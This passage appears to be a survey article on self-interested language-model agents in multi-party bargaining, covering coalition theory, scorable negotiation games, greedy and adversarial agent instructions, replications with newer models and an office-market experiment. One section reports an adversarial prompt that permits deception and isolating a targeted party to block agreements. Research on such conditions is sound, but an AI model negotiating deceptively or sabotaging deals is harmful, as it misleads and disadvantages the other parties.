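# Self-interested language-model agents in multi-party bargaining: how their strategies diverge and what that does to agreements

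## Bargaining among several parties and how language models take part

Bargaining is how parties who could gain from an agreement settle its terms, as when an employer and a union negotiate wages. Multi-party bargaining involves three or more parties, such as a developer, a ministry and the residents of a valley negotiating over a dam. Unlike in two-party bargaining, some of the parties can often reach a deal without the rest.

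Researchers now run such negotiations with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A language-model agent is a program built around one of these models that reads the state of a negotiation and makes an offer or casts a vote. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation it bargains for. Companies already use language models in contract discussions and supplier negotiations, as Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. In experiments, the principal is usually fictional, and the researchers write its interests into the agent's instructions. They often also tell the agent to get as much as it can for its own side. Agents given that instruction can still bargain differently, and these differences affect whether a group reaches an agreement and what its terms are.

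### Deals, scores and thresholds

Many of these experiments use scorable games, which give negotiation outcomes numerical scores. In Sarker and colleagues' game, five parties, including a company and the ministry that funds it, negotiate over a project. They negotiate five issues, such as budget, location and compensation, each with four options. A *deal* picks one option for every issue, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals.

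Each party holds a private table of points, and its *score* for a deal is the sum of the points for the chosen options. For example, a ministry might give 40 points to a small budget, 10 to a large one, 25 to a northern site and none to a southern one. It would then score a small northern project at 65 and a large northern one at 35. Each party also has an *acceptance threshold*, the lowest score at which it should accept. This is usually the value of its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what it gets if the talks fail. With a threshold of 50, the ministry should accept the small northern project and refuse the large one. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) also compute two figures for every proposal in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, the source of the six-party game that Sarker and colleagues adapted. The *own score* is the proposal's value to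 the agent that made it, and the *collective score* is its average value across all parties.

*Surplus* is the value a deal creates beyond what the parties would have without it. The simplest case has one buyer and one seller, as in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If the buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller will take no less than 70, the surplus is 30. Any price from 70 to 100 leaves neither side worse off, and the price determines only how they split the 30.

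When the parties trade several goods, the size of the surplus also depends on which trades they agree to. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90. If the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains $0.30 and the second $0.40. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no party can be made better off without making another worse off, so the allocation before this trade is not efficient.

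Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total surplus that each group could reach without leaving any player worse off than at the start. They compared 216 human participants, agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro (both models from 2024), and purpose-built statistical programs. None averaged more than 80% of the maximum. Some loss is expected because, when valuations are private, no decentralised bargaining procedure can both guarantee an efficient result and make honesty each party's best policy.

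Games like these are *mixed-motive games*, in which the parties gain from agreeing but compete over the terms. An agent can therefore score poorly either by holding out until the deal collapses or by conceding so early that the others take most of the surplus.

### What a third party adds

When two parties bargain, each has a veto because a deal needs both. A larger group needs a voting rule to settle whose consent is enough. Nicholas Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) describes these rules by a quota, the share of voters who must support a change, which ranges from just over half (majority rule) to everyone (unanimity). Sarker and colleagues require four votes out of five and count the proposer as a supporter of its own deal. A rule can also give some parties more power than others. In the six-party game, as *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable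 Games* (2026) restates it, five of the six must accept, including two parties with a veto.

Any rule short of unanimity lets a *coalition*, a subset of the parties acting together, impose terms on the others. The standard illustration has three players dividing a sum by majority vote. Let the sum be 300:

- Players 1 and 2 vote for 150 each, which leaves player 3 with nothing.
- Player 3 offers player 1 a better deal: 200 for player 1 and 100 for player 3. Both gain, and they are a majority.
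- Player 2, now with nothing, offers player 3 200 and asks for 100. Both gain again.
- Player 1 now has nothing, and proposes to player 2 that they go back to 150 each. Both prefer that, and the group is where it began.

A cleverer opening proposal would not help. In any division of the 300 some player gets a positive amount, so the other two together have less than 300. Those two can vote themselves the whole sum and share the difference. Narahari (2012), in *The Core*, states the same result in algebra. For a division to be safe, every pair of players must already hold at least 300 between them:

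x₁ + x₂ ≥ 300, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 300, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 300

Adding the three lines counts each share twice, so the shares would have to total at least 450, but there are only 300 to divide. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on the *core*, and here it is empty. Miller describes the general pattern as a Condorcet cycle, in which each option loses to another and a different majority wins each vote.

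Adding more players does not solve the problem. *Timeless Decision Theory* recounts the economist Robin Hanson's version, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie. Six agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then approach the four who were left out, offer them half the pie to share, and keep a quarter each. All six members of the new majority are better off than before.

What changes the picture is who can block whom. Narahari works through four versions of the three-player game:

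| Who can award the 300 | Divisions that no coalition can improve on |
|---|---|
| Only all three together | Every division of the full 300 |
| Players 1 and 2 together | Any split between players 1 and 2, with nothing for player 3 |
| Player 1 with either of the others | 300 for player 1 |
| Any two players | None |

In the third version, player 1 has a veto and the other two are interchangeable, so those two can undercut each other until both ask for almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to the rules that researchers use with language models. If five players needed four votes to divide a fixed sum, the core would again be empty, since any four could take the fifth's share. If two of the players also held vetoes, only divisions that gave the whole sum to those two would be in the core. Stable agreements are easier to find in scorable games, because some deals meet nearly every party's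 threshold and the parties cannot freely transfer points.

When the core is empty, every division is open to challenge, but bargaining can still end. Narahari points out that players may have bound themselves to a coalition, or may stay in one for fear that the next round of talks will leave them worse off. The rules can also stop the bargaining. Sarker and colleagues end the game at the first deal to win four votes, which makes the order in which parties speak matter.

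The voting rule also affects how much a good fallback helps a player. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analysed a model in which talks may break down after any failed round, and each player then receives a fixed sum. Under unanimity, a player with a larger sum always does better in equilibrium. Under any weaker rule, a larger sum can reduce what the player expects to get. This is likely because the others would have to offer that player more to win its vote, so they leave it out of their majority. Their experiments with three human players supported several, but not all, of the model's main predictions.

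The parties also cannot see each other's scores. A proposer in the five-party game needs three votes besides its own, but it has only a rough description of what the others care about. A party may vote no because the deal falls below its threshold, because it is holding out for more, or because it wants no agreement at all. The proposer has to guess the reason for several parties at once, and a change that wins one vote can lose another.

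### What the two-party models predict

For two parties, economic theory does give a definite answer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set out the two main models and the link between them. John Nash's solution, from 1950, is the deal that maximises the product

(u₁ − q₁)(u₂ − q₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the deal to the two parties, and q₁ and q₂ are what they get without one. If two people who care only about money divide 100 and get nothing if they fail, the product is largest at 50 each. If the first would get 20 without a deal, it is largest at 60 and 40: the first keeps the 20, and the two share the remaining 80 equally. Binmore and colleagues add a caution about what counts as q. A fallback that the parties land on when talks break down belongs there. An outside offer that a party could take at any time makes no difference unless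 it beats what the party would get by bargaining.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to split a cake of size 1, and each round of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Suppose the proposer can expect a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps 1 − δx, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 53% and the responder 47%. This is the only outcome in which neither player relies on a threat it would not carry out. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches one half each, which is also Nash's solution.

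The uniqueness disappears with a third player, even when everyone must consent. Binmore and colleagues give an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns to propose and both of the others must accept. If δ is at least one half, *any* division can be an equilibrium. The players begin by expecting a particular division. If a proposer asks for more than that division allows, at least one of the two responders must be getting less than half, and everyone now expects that responder to receive the entire cake in the next round. That is worth at least half the cake now, so the responder refuses. Expectations of this kind can sustain any starting division. Ray's *Binding Agreements I* (2006) gives a related construction for n players that works when δ exceeds 1/(n − 1), a condition two players cannot meet because δ would have to be above 1.

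Theorists can restore a single prediction by assuming that players ignore history and always act the same way in the same situation. The prediction then depends on how the next proposer is chosen. With three players and δ = 0.9, Ray's formulas give the first proposer a 36% share if whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, and 40% if the next proposer is chosen at random. The gap closes as δ approaches 1.

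Another reason these bargaining models cannot settle how language-model agents will bargain is that much of the variation among such agents is in skill and habit. Nash assumed that the two sides were highly rational and "equal in bargaining skill", and Binmore and colleagues set questions of skill aside as psychology.

### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory of its own from one call to the next. Everything an agent has to go on must be in the *prompt*, the text that the surrounding program sends to the model. A turn in the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues goes like this:

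1. The program starts the prompt with the agent's fixed context: the description of the project and the parties, the agent's own scores and threshold, its role, and the rules.
2. It adds the public history of the most recent rounds, with each round's deal, the votes, and the reasons that the parties gave.
3. It adds the task for this turn, which is either to propose a complete deal or to vote on the current one.
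4. The model returns private reasoning in a "scratchpad", an action (a deal or a vote), and a public explanation. The program copies only the action and the explanation into the shared history.

All voters in a round see the same deal and the same history, and none sees another's vote before casting its own. Rounds older than the history window drop out of the prompt, so an agent can lose track of an earlier concession. Abdelnabi and colleagues partly make up for this by having each agent write a secret plan, which the program feeds back to that agent on its next turn.

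Researchers also have to decide what counts as an offer, because a price mentioned in free conversation might be a firm proposal, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues, who studied two-party negotiations, therefore gave their agents one command for making offers and another for sending chat messages. A program can then calculate each side's surplus without interpreting the conversation.

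The prompt also sets an agent's goal. A *self-interested instruction* is a prompt that tells an agent to maximise its own score or its principal's benefit, and an agent can follow it without having desires of its own. In experiments by Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-4 agents argued for strong environmental protection when their assigned scores rewarded it and against it when the scores did not. The same model took both sides, so the scores explain the positions better than any conviction in the model would.

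A model can still have bargaining habits that nobody put in the prompt. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest a possible cause: a common training method that rewards answers people rate highly. People tend to like agreeable answers, so an agent trained this way may concede too soon. If this explanation is right, the habit is a tendency in how the agent pursues its assigned goal, not a rival goal.

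### Three sources of difference

An agent's *strategy* is its pattern of opening offers, concessions, arguments and acceptances during a negotiation. Two agents' strategies can differ for three kinds of reasons.

An *assigned difference* is a difference between agents that the designer introduced through the role, scores, persona or instructions. Sarker and colleagues tell some agents to count any deal as a success if it clears their threshold and protects their main priorities. They tell others to aim higher and to concede only when they have evidence that the other parties are unlikely to offer more. If an agent in the second group holds out longer, its prompt is the obvious explanation.

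A *model difference* comes from using different language models under the same instruction. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of its trials. In the five-party game, baseline agreement rates ranged from 41.5% with Grok-4.1-Fast to 95.5% with GPT-5.4-Mini, both in their reasoning modes. However, Sarker and colleagues also report a 14.7% rate of invalid agreements for GPT-5.4-Mini, in which a party accepted less than its own threshold, and none for Grok.

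An *interaction difference* arises between agents with the same model and instruction during the bargaining itself. For example, if a third party kept its word to one agent but broke it with the other, the first may vote for the third party's next proposal and the second against it. In the five-party game, each agent can carry private trust scores for the others from one game to the next, so two agents may trust a third differently. Those agents also have different points tables, however, so the game does not isolate interaction differences.

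To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to vary one thing and hold the others constant. Qian and colleagues came close to this in their three-player game by drawing chip values at random and replaying the same starting positions with each kind of player. In the version with three colours of chip, language-model agents reached 62% of the maximum surplus and humans 59%, but they played quite differently. GPT-4o agents made cautious offers that the others usually accepted, while humans made offers that looked fairer and were refused more often. Every group in that study contained only one kind of player. A *mixed population*, whose agents differ in model, instruction or strategy, may behave in ways that uniform groups don't show. A principal choosing which agent to send into a mixed population also faces a strategic decision, which researchers call a meta-game.

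## What changes when an agent is told to maximise its own benefit

A designer can make one agent differ from the others by rewriting its goal and leaving its scores, its role and the rest of the game unchanged. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this in their six-party game, released in 2023 and revised in 2024. Nearly all their results on self-interested agents come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

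### The six-party game

According to *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), the story comes from HarborCo, a negotiation-class exercise. A company wants to build a sports park on the coast and needs a grant from a ministry. An environmental group wants limits on the project, and neighbouring cities want compensation for the tourists they expect to lose. The local governor and a labour union support the project but want better terms. The parties have to settle five issues: the grant (four options), the compensation (five), the share of jobs for union members (four), the location (three) and the environmental measures (three). There are 720 possible deals.

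A party can score at most 100 points from a deal, and the private thresholds range from 30 for the governor to 65 for the ministry. The company and the ministry hold the two vetoes. Under the game's five-of-six rule, 55 of the 720 deals meet enough thresholds to pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties.

The company opens with the deal it likes best. The agents then take 24 turns in random order, four each, backing earlier deals or proposing new ones. The company closes with a final proposal. A program then checks the proposal against the six score tables and records an agreement if the deal passes, without a vote. The other five agents can therefore change the outcome only by changing what the company proposes.

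### From instructions to weights

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe every instruction with one formula. Party *i* considers the deals that clear its own threshold and proposes the deal π with the highest value of

f(π) = wᵢSᵢ(π) + Σ wⱼŜⱼ(π)

Here Sᵢ(π) is the party's own score for the deal, and the sum runs over the other five parties. Ŝⱼ(π) is its estimate of party *j*'s score. The weights w set how much each party's score counts. The three instructions differ in these weights and in what the agent gets if the talks fail:

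| Instruction | Weight on own score | Weights on the others | Score if there is no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising | No larger than the weight on any other party | At least as large as its own | Its threshold |
| Greedy | Much larger than any other weight | Comparatively small | Its threshold |
| Adversarial | Much larger than any other weight | Comparatively small, and negative for a party it targets | More than any deal can give |

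The agents receive the instruction in ordinary words rather than as a formula, and Abdelnabi and colleagues publish the wording in full. An agent given the compromising prompt is instructed to seek a balanced agreement and to show flexibility and empathy with the other parties. An agent given the greedy prompt is instructed not to put much weight on the others' preferences, to raise its own score as far as possible and to use any negotiation tactic that helps. It may give way on the issues that matter least to it, and it should take care not to ruin the deal, because its goal is still a deal above its threshold. The hard bargainers in the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues are a later version of the same idea.

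The greedy prompt differs from the compromising one in more than its goal. It has no separate step for working out what the others may prefer, which the compromising agent must do before it proposes anything. The greedy agent is instead told to observe the others and look for a move that might raise its own score. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed the preference step from the prompts of six compromising GPT-4 agents, the share of games ending in agreement fell from 81% to 60%. Some of the damage from a greedy instruction could therefore come from the agent thinking less carefully about the other parties, whom a self-interested negotiator needs to understand as much as a generous one does.

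### Two ways to read "maximise your benefit"

A small example shows what a large weight on one's own score does. Parties A, B and C must all agree, and each needs a score above 45. A chooses between three proposals and knows what each is worth to everyone:

| Deal | A | B | C | Total with equal weights | Total with weight 5 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 40 | 160 | 520 |
| Y | 65 | 60 | 60 | 185 | 445 |
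| Z | 50 | 85 | 55 | 190 | 390 |

If A weights all three parties equally, it proposes Z, which has the highest total. All three accept it, although A gets only 50. If A gives itself a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1, it proposes X. B and C refuse because X gives them less than they need, and A ends up with its fallback. If A instead looks for the best deal for itself that the others will accept, it proposes Y and gets 65.

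"Maximise your benefit" can thus mean that an agent should prefer deals in which its own score is high, which is what the weights express. It can also mean that the agent should end the negotiation with as much as possible, which depends on what the others will accept. The formula covers only the first meaning, because it checks a deal only against the agent's own threshold. Under the second meaning, X is the worst of the three proposals for A.

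A's proposal also depends on how much weight it gives its own score. If A puts weight w on its own score and 1 on each of the others, the totals are 90w + 70 for X, 65w + 120 for Y and 50w + 140 for Z. A proposes Z when w is below 4/3, Y when it is between 4/3 and 2, and X when it is above 2. A therefore gets a better deal if it mildly favours its own score than if it weights all scores equally, but it gets only its fallback if it strongly favours its own.

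In practice A would have to guess what B and C will accept. Suppose A's fallback is worth 45 and A thinks X will pass with probability p. Proposing X is then worth 90p + 45(1 − p), or 45 + 45p, on average. That beats the certain 65 from Y whenever p is above 4/9, or about 44%. An agent that follows the second reading will therefore also propose X if it misjudges the others' thresholds and puts p above 4/9. This means one failed offer is not enough to show which reading an agent is following. Its reaction to the refusal is better evidence, because an agent that cares about the final result should move to Y once it learns that X cannot pass.

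Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that self-interest can be compatible with concession, since a greedy agent may have reason to offer a veto party more if that makes an agreement possible, even when its own score stays the same. The greedy prompt's warning about ruining the deal also gives the agent a reason to concede, but the agent has to judge how far it can push without knowing anyone else's threshold.

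### Agreement among GPT-4 agents

The table gives the share of games in which the final proposal passed and the share in which it satisfied all six parties. Every agent ran on GPT-4 and was instructed either to be greedy or to compromise.

| Greedy parties | Deal passed | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| The environmental group | 57% | 30% |
| The company, which makes the final proposal | 27% | 9% |
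| The governor and the union | 65% | 15% |
| All six | 26% | 11% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each condition 20 times with a different order of speakers, so one game changes a result by about five percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 59–93% for the compromising group, 36–76% for the group with a greedy environmental party, and 13–49% for the group with a greedy company. The harm from a greedy company is clear. The drop from 81% to 57% with a greedy environmental party could be partly or wholly chance. The samples are also too small to show that two greedy beneficiaries do less damage than one greedy environmental party, although they did slightly less in these games.

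Which agent was greedy mattered more than how many were. Making only the company greedy lowered agreement as much as making everyone greedy. This fits the rules, because the company alone decides what the program checks, and any other greedy party has to persuade it first.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also built a negotiator without a language model. It starts from a random deal, and the parties take turns changing one option at a time, with the company going last. Each party starts with the issue that matters most to it and stops when the deal reaches its threshold. This method produced a passing deal 37% of the time, more often than GPT-4 agents did with a greedy company. When the researchers asked GPT-4 agents to propose random deals, 10% of 120 games ended in agreement.

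With every agent compromising, the researchers raised the agents' thresholds until only 30 of the 720 deals could pass, and agreement fell from 81% to 65%. When only 17 deals could pass, it fell to 30%, close to the figure for a greedy company. A principal who sets an agent's minimum too high can therefore block about as many agreements as one who tells the agent to be greedy, even if the agent is polite and flexible.

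Larger groups also succeeded less often. When the researchers dropped parties from the game and required agreements to satisfy every remaining party, compromising GPT-4 agents succeeded in 90% of games with three parties, 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with six. They did not repeat the greedy conditions in smaller groups, so the experiment cannot show whether one greedy agent does more harm in a larger group.

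### What the greedy agents offered

Agreement rates do not show whether an agent followed its instruction, so Abdelnabi and colleagues tracked each proposal's score for the agent that made it and its collective score. They compared the environmental group's proposals under all three instructions, using the same score table each time. As a compromiser, it made the proposals that were worth least to itself, and their collective score was high. As a greedy agent, it asked for more, but the collective score stayed fairly high, so it was still looking for deals that others might accept. As an adversary, it asked for a lot and the collective score was low.

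The company's offers changed in a similar way. A compromising company began with its ideal deal and gave up points turn by turn, while the collective score rose. A greedy company gave up less and kept its own score higher.

The prompts did not name a deal to propose, so the agent had to turn a general instruction into a choice among 720 combinations. GPT-3.5 could not do this reliably. In the adversarial role, it made offers that neither raised its own score nor lowered the others' in the way the instruction required. It also had trouble with the arithmetic, and with its best prompt, 19% of its proposals as a compromiser fell below its own threshold, against 1.4% for GPT-4. For a model this weak, changing the instruction may affect the tone of its messages more than the content of its offers.

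Agents told to compromise do not always make compromising offers either. One version of the prompt asked agents to calculate their score for each earlier deal, infer the others' preferences, list three candidate deals and then choose one. GPT-4 agents with that prompt tended to pick the deal that scored highest for themselves, and they reached agreement only 15% of the time. With the same compromising goal but no score calculation or candidate list, they reached agreement 81% of the time. The format of the private reasoning made a larger difference here than the greedy instruction.

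### When the group gives a greedy agent too much

In some games, the other parties gave the greedy agent nearly everything it asked for. Abdelnabi and colleagues show one session in which all the parties converged on the deal that gave the greedy agent its highest possible score. Such a result can hurt the rest of the group and can also stop the deal from passing.

The score tables that Abdelnabi and colleagues published make it possible to work out why. The table below scores four deals for every party, with each party's threshold in brackets. GPT-4 agents proposed the first two deals in games with a greedy environmental group, and no agent in those examples proposed the other two.

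| Deal | Company (55) | Ministry (65) | Cities (31) | Environmental group (50) | Governor (30) | Union (50) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer by the greedy environmental group | 35 | 44 | 82 | 100 | 64 | 74 | No |
| Final proposal by a company in a greedy game | 55 | 54 | 33 | 100 | 65 | 73 | No |
| Alternative that also gives the environmental group 100 | 56 | 80 | 48 | 100 | 34 | 26 | Yes |
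| Best passing deal for the company | 77 | 65 | 34 | 47 | 60 | 56 | Yes |

The environmental group scores points on only two issues, the location and the environmental measures. In the first deal, it demanded the strictest option on both and offered to support the other parties on everything else, which it could do without losing any points. It proposed the largest grant, the highest compensation and all the jobs for union members, which gave the governor, the cities and the union what each wanted most. The offer was a clever way to find allies, but it could not have passed because these terms came at a loss to the company and the ministry, the two parties with vetoes.

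The second deal shows a compromising company trying to satisfy everyone. In its private reasoning, the company treated the strict location and the strongest environmental measures as settled because all the parties seemed to agree on them. It began with a grant of £1.5 billion, compensation of £200 million and two union jobs for every other job, which gave it 44 points, 11 below its threshold. To make up the difference, it raised the grant to £2 billion and cut the compensation to £100 million, which brought its score to exactly 55. But the ministry pays the grant, and the ministry's score fell to 54, too low for the deal to pass.

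The company could have solved the problem by changing one option. If it had kept the original grant and compensation but dropped the preference for union members, it would have scored 56 and the ministry 80 (the third deal in the table). That deal passes, meets the environmental group's demands in full, and leaves only the union below its threshold. The greedy demands were therefore compatible with an agreement, but the company did not find it.

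The fourth deal gives the company 77 points, the most it can get from any deal that can pass. Because the program only checks the score tables, a company that knew the others' scores could propose this deal in every game and always get 77. That company would be entirely self-interested, and every game would end in agreement. The actual greedy company failed to reach agreement in 73% of its games, and each time it got only the 55 points it would have had without any talks.

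Greed could still have benefited the company on average, but only within narrow limits. A greedy company made a passing proposal a third as often as a compromising one (27% against 81%), so each success had to earn it three times as many points above its threshold of 55 to match the compromising company's average. Its maximum score was 77, so it could gain at most 22 points above the threshold. Greed therefore left the company worse off on average if the compromising company's successful deals averaged more than about 62 points.

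Greed was more likely to benefit the environmental group. Agreement fell from 81% to 57% when it was greedy, so to break even it needed about 1.4 times as many points above its threshold from each successful deal. Moving from 70 points to 100 would more than achieve that, since its gain above the threshold would rise from 20 to 50. An instruction that is bad for the parties as a whole can therefore be good for the principal who gives it, especially when the agent is not the one making the final proposal. In a real market, a principal whose aggressive agent loses a deal may also be able to look for another partner, which the parties in this game cannot do.

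When the governor and the union were greedy, the main effect was on the ministry, whose average score from the company's later proposals was slightly lower and varied more. The governor and the union share several of the company's interests, including a large grant, but the ministry does not. Because the ministry has a veto, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest its lower and more variable scores as a reason fewer deals passed.

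### Agents instructed to prevent a deal

The adversarial instruction gives an agent a reason to want the talks to fail. In the prompt that Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote for the environmental group, the group gets 150 points if the talks end without a deal, more than any agreement could give it. The prompt permits deception and suggests isolating one party by promoting deals that this party will oppose and others might support. If a deal looks likely anyway, the agent should get the highest score it can from it.

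Games still ended in agreement 63% of the time when the adversary chose its own victim and 58% of the time when the prompt named a target. These rates are not directly comparable with the 81% for a compromising group. Normally a deal can pass with any one party dissatisfied, provided that party has no veto. Here the adversary is that party, so the deal has to satisfy all five of the others.

The adversary without an assigned target was easy to spot because its proposals were far from what the majority wanted. In some games another agent noted this in its private reasoning. The compromising agents often repeated the majority's position and moved towards deals that the company and the ministry were likely to accept. The targeted attack worked better, particularly when the adversary wanted some of the same things as the two veto parties and could side with them against the target. The company's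 proposals, including its final one, gave the target a lower average score than in the untargeted games.

Games with a greedy environmental group reached agreement about as often as games with an adversarial one, although only the adversarial group was trying to prevent a deal. One possible reason is that the greedy agent was harder to dismiss, because it stated clearly what it wanted most, offered something in return and kept supporting the project, while the adversary's deals stood out as hostile. This is a conjecture, since there were about 20 games per condition and the test for success differed.

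### Stronger and weaker models at one table

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested a mixed group in which all the agents were told to compromise but some ran on GPT-3.5, so the agents differed in model rather than in instructions.

| Models | Deal passed |
|---|---|
| All GPT-4 | 81% |
| Governor and union on GPT-3.5, the rest on GPT-4 | 62% |
| Company on GPT-3.5, the rest on GPT-4 | 50% |
| All GPT-3.5 | 20% |

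The company's agent again had the largest effect. Unlike the greedy company, which asked for too much, the GPT-3.5 company often asked for too little, and towards the end of the talks it proposed deals below its own threshold. Such a deal fails even if it satisfies everyone else, because the company's score must meet its threshold too. When GPT-3.5 agents in other roles proposed deals that were bad for themselves, the other agents sometimes carried those deals forward.

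When GPT-4 played the company making the proposals, another party could also score lower with GPT-3.5 representing it than with GPT-4. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a fairness issue, since people who can only afford a weaker assistant may get worse deals even if nobody intends to exploit them. Low agreement in a mixed group therefore doesn't prove that some agent is greedy. To establish that, an observer would have to compare each agent's offers with its threshold, which outsiders normally cannot see.

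### Repetitions with newer models

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the greedy and adversarial conditions with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, also playing 20 games per condition. When all the agents compromised, deals passed in 55% of games with GPT-4o mini and 85% with Qwen. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction raised or lowered each model's rate from this baseline.

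| Change from an all-compromising group | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy environmental group | −24 | +25 | +10 |
| Greedy company | −54 | −10 | −35 |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | −16 | +40 | −10 |
| All greedy | −55 | −5 | −70 |
| Adversary without an assigned target | −18 | +35 | 0 |
| Adversary with an assigned target | −23 | +15 | 0 |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the original finding holds and that greedy and adversarial agents harm the group. Their figures only partly support this. All three models reached agreement less often when the company was greedy and when everyone was greedy, although the falls for GPT-4o mini were two games and one game out of 20, respectively. In the other four conditions, GPT-4o mini agents agreed more often than when all were compromising. The rise from 55% to 95% with two greedy beneficiaries is hard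 to attribute to chance.

The greedy instruction's effect on the agents as a whole depended on the model and on the greedy agent's role, but its effect on that agent's own score was more consistent. In both newer models, the environmental group scored higher with the greedy instruction than with the compromising one. In the last round, its score was about 13 points above the overall figure for all the agents with GPT-4o mini and about 25 points above it with Qwen. Qwen agents seem to have followed the instruction more strongly.

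Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that agreement was higher because the other parties responded to one demanding agent by conceding earlier or building broader coalitions. The score table points to another possible explanation. A compromise on the middle options for both location and environmental measures gives the environmental group only 47 points, three below its threshold. The rules allow only one dissatisfied party, so if the environmental agent settles for that compromise, the company has to satisfy all the others. If the agent holds out for more on either issue, it can clear its threshold, and the deal can then pass with a different party dissatisfied. Some stubbornness would then help the group, much as a moderate weight on its own score helped A in the three-deal example.

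The two studies also scored the games differently. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the original program lowered the company's threshold by 10 points in every game, although the company's prompt promised it a 10-point bonus only if all the parties agreed. The original program also used the company's last valid proposal when it could not read the final one. Both choices can raise the agreement rate, and the first directly affects the greedy games. In one of them, a compromising company proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself in the hope of earning the bonus. According to the score tables, the deal satisfied all five other parties, but it passes only with the company's lowered threshold.

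Among the newer models, prompt format affected GPT-4o mini more than Qwen. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested compromising agents with all 16 combinations of four reasoning steps, agreement ranged from 5% to 65% for GPT-4o mini and from 80% to 95% for Qwen. A 25-point increase from a greedy instruction is weaker evidence of the instruction's effect in a model whose agreement rate can change by 60 points when its reasoning steps are edited. The original GPT-4 results also varied with sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When Abdelnabi and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, agreement in the compromising group fell from 81% to 68%.

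Stronger reasoning makes the basic game much easier. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. When all agents were told to compromise, the models reached passing deals in 95% and 90% of games and satisfied all six parties in 55% and 65%. The researchers gave the greedy instructions only to GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. The existing runs do not show whether a greedy agent that reasons well would find deals like the 77-point one and do little harm to agreement, or would become better at getting the others to give way.

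Outside bargaining, a selfish persona can make a model cooperate more than a cooperative persona does. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports on five newer models that played a cooperation game with either a cooperative or a selfish persona. The experimenters multiplied all payoffs by a common factor, which should not change the best choice for a player who wants the highest payoff. When the factor was a tenth or less, all five models cooperated more with the selfish persona than with the cooperative one. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale tested.

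## How much the instruction matters compared with the model

When Abdelnabi and colleagues told the company in their six-party game to be greedy, agreement among GPT-4 agents fell from 81% to 27%. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models on a market among its own employees, found that aggressive instructions had no clear effect on prices or sales, but that the choice of model had a clear effect. These results point in opposite directions on whether a principal who wants better deals should work more on the prompt or pay for a stronger model.

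Some of the conflict comes from what people put in a prompt. A minimum price or a figure for the cost of delay changes which deals are worth accepting, but the word "aggressive" doesn't, and it leaves the agent to work out what to do differently.

### An office market with two models

For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they would sell and at what price, what they hoped to buy, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate, and the answers shaped the agent's prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents took turns in random order in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal without consulting the people they represented. Each deal needed the consent of only one buyer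 and one seller.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and interview answers. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and the participants later met to exchange the goods. More than 500 items were listed in that market, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

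Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average was only 5.4 deals per person (186 deals among 69 people, counting each deal for both buyer and seller).

Anthropic gave each item its own baseline in the statistical analysis, so that it compared prices only for the same item. The estimates use the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05.

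Some individual gaps were much wider. The same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by a Haiku agent and $65 when represented by an Opus agent. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Haiku opened at $40 for the ruby and came down, while Opus opened at $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up.

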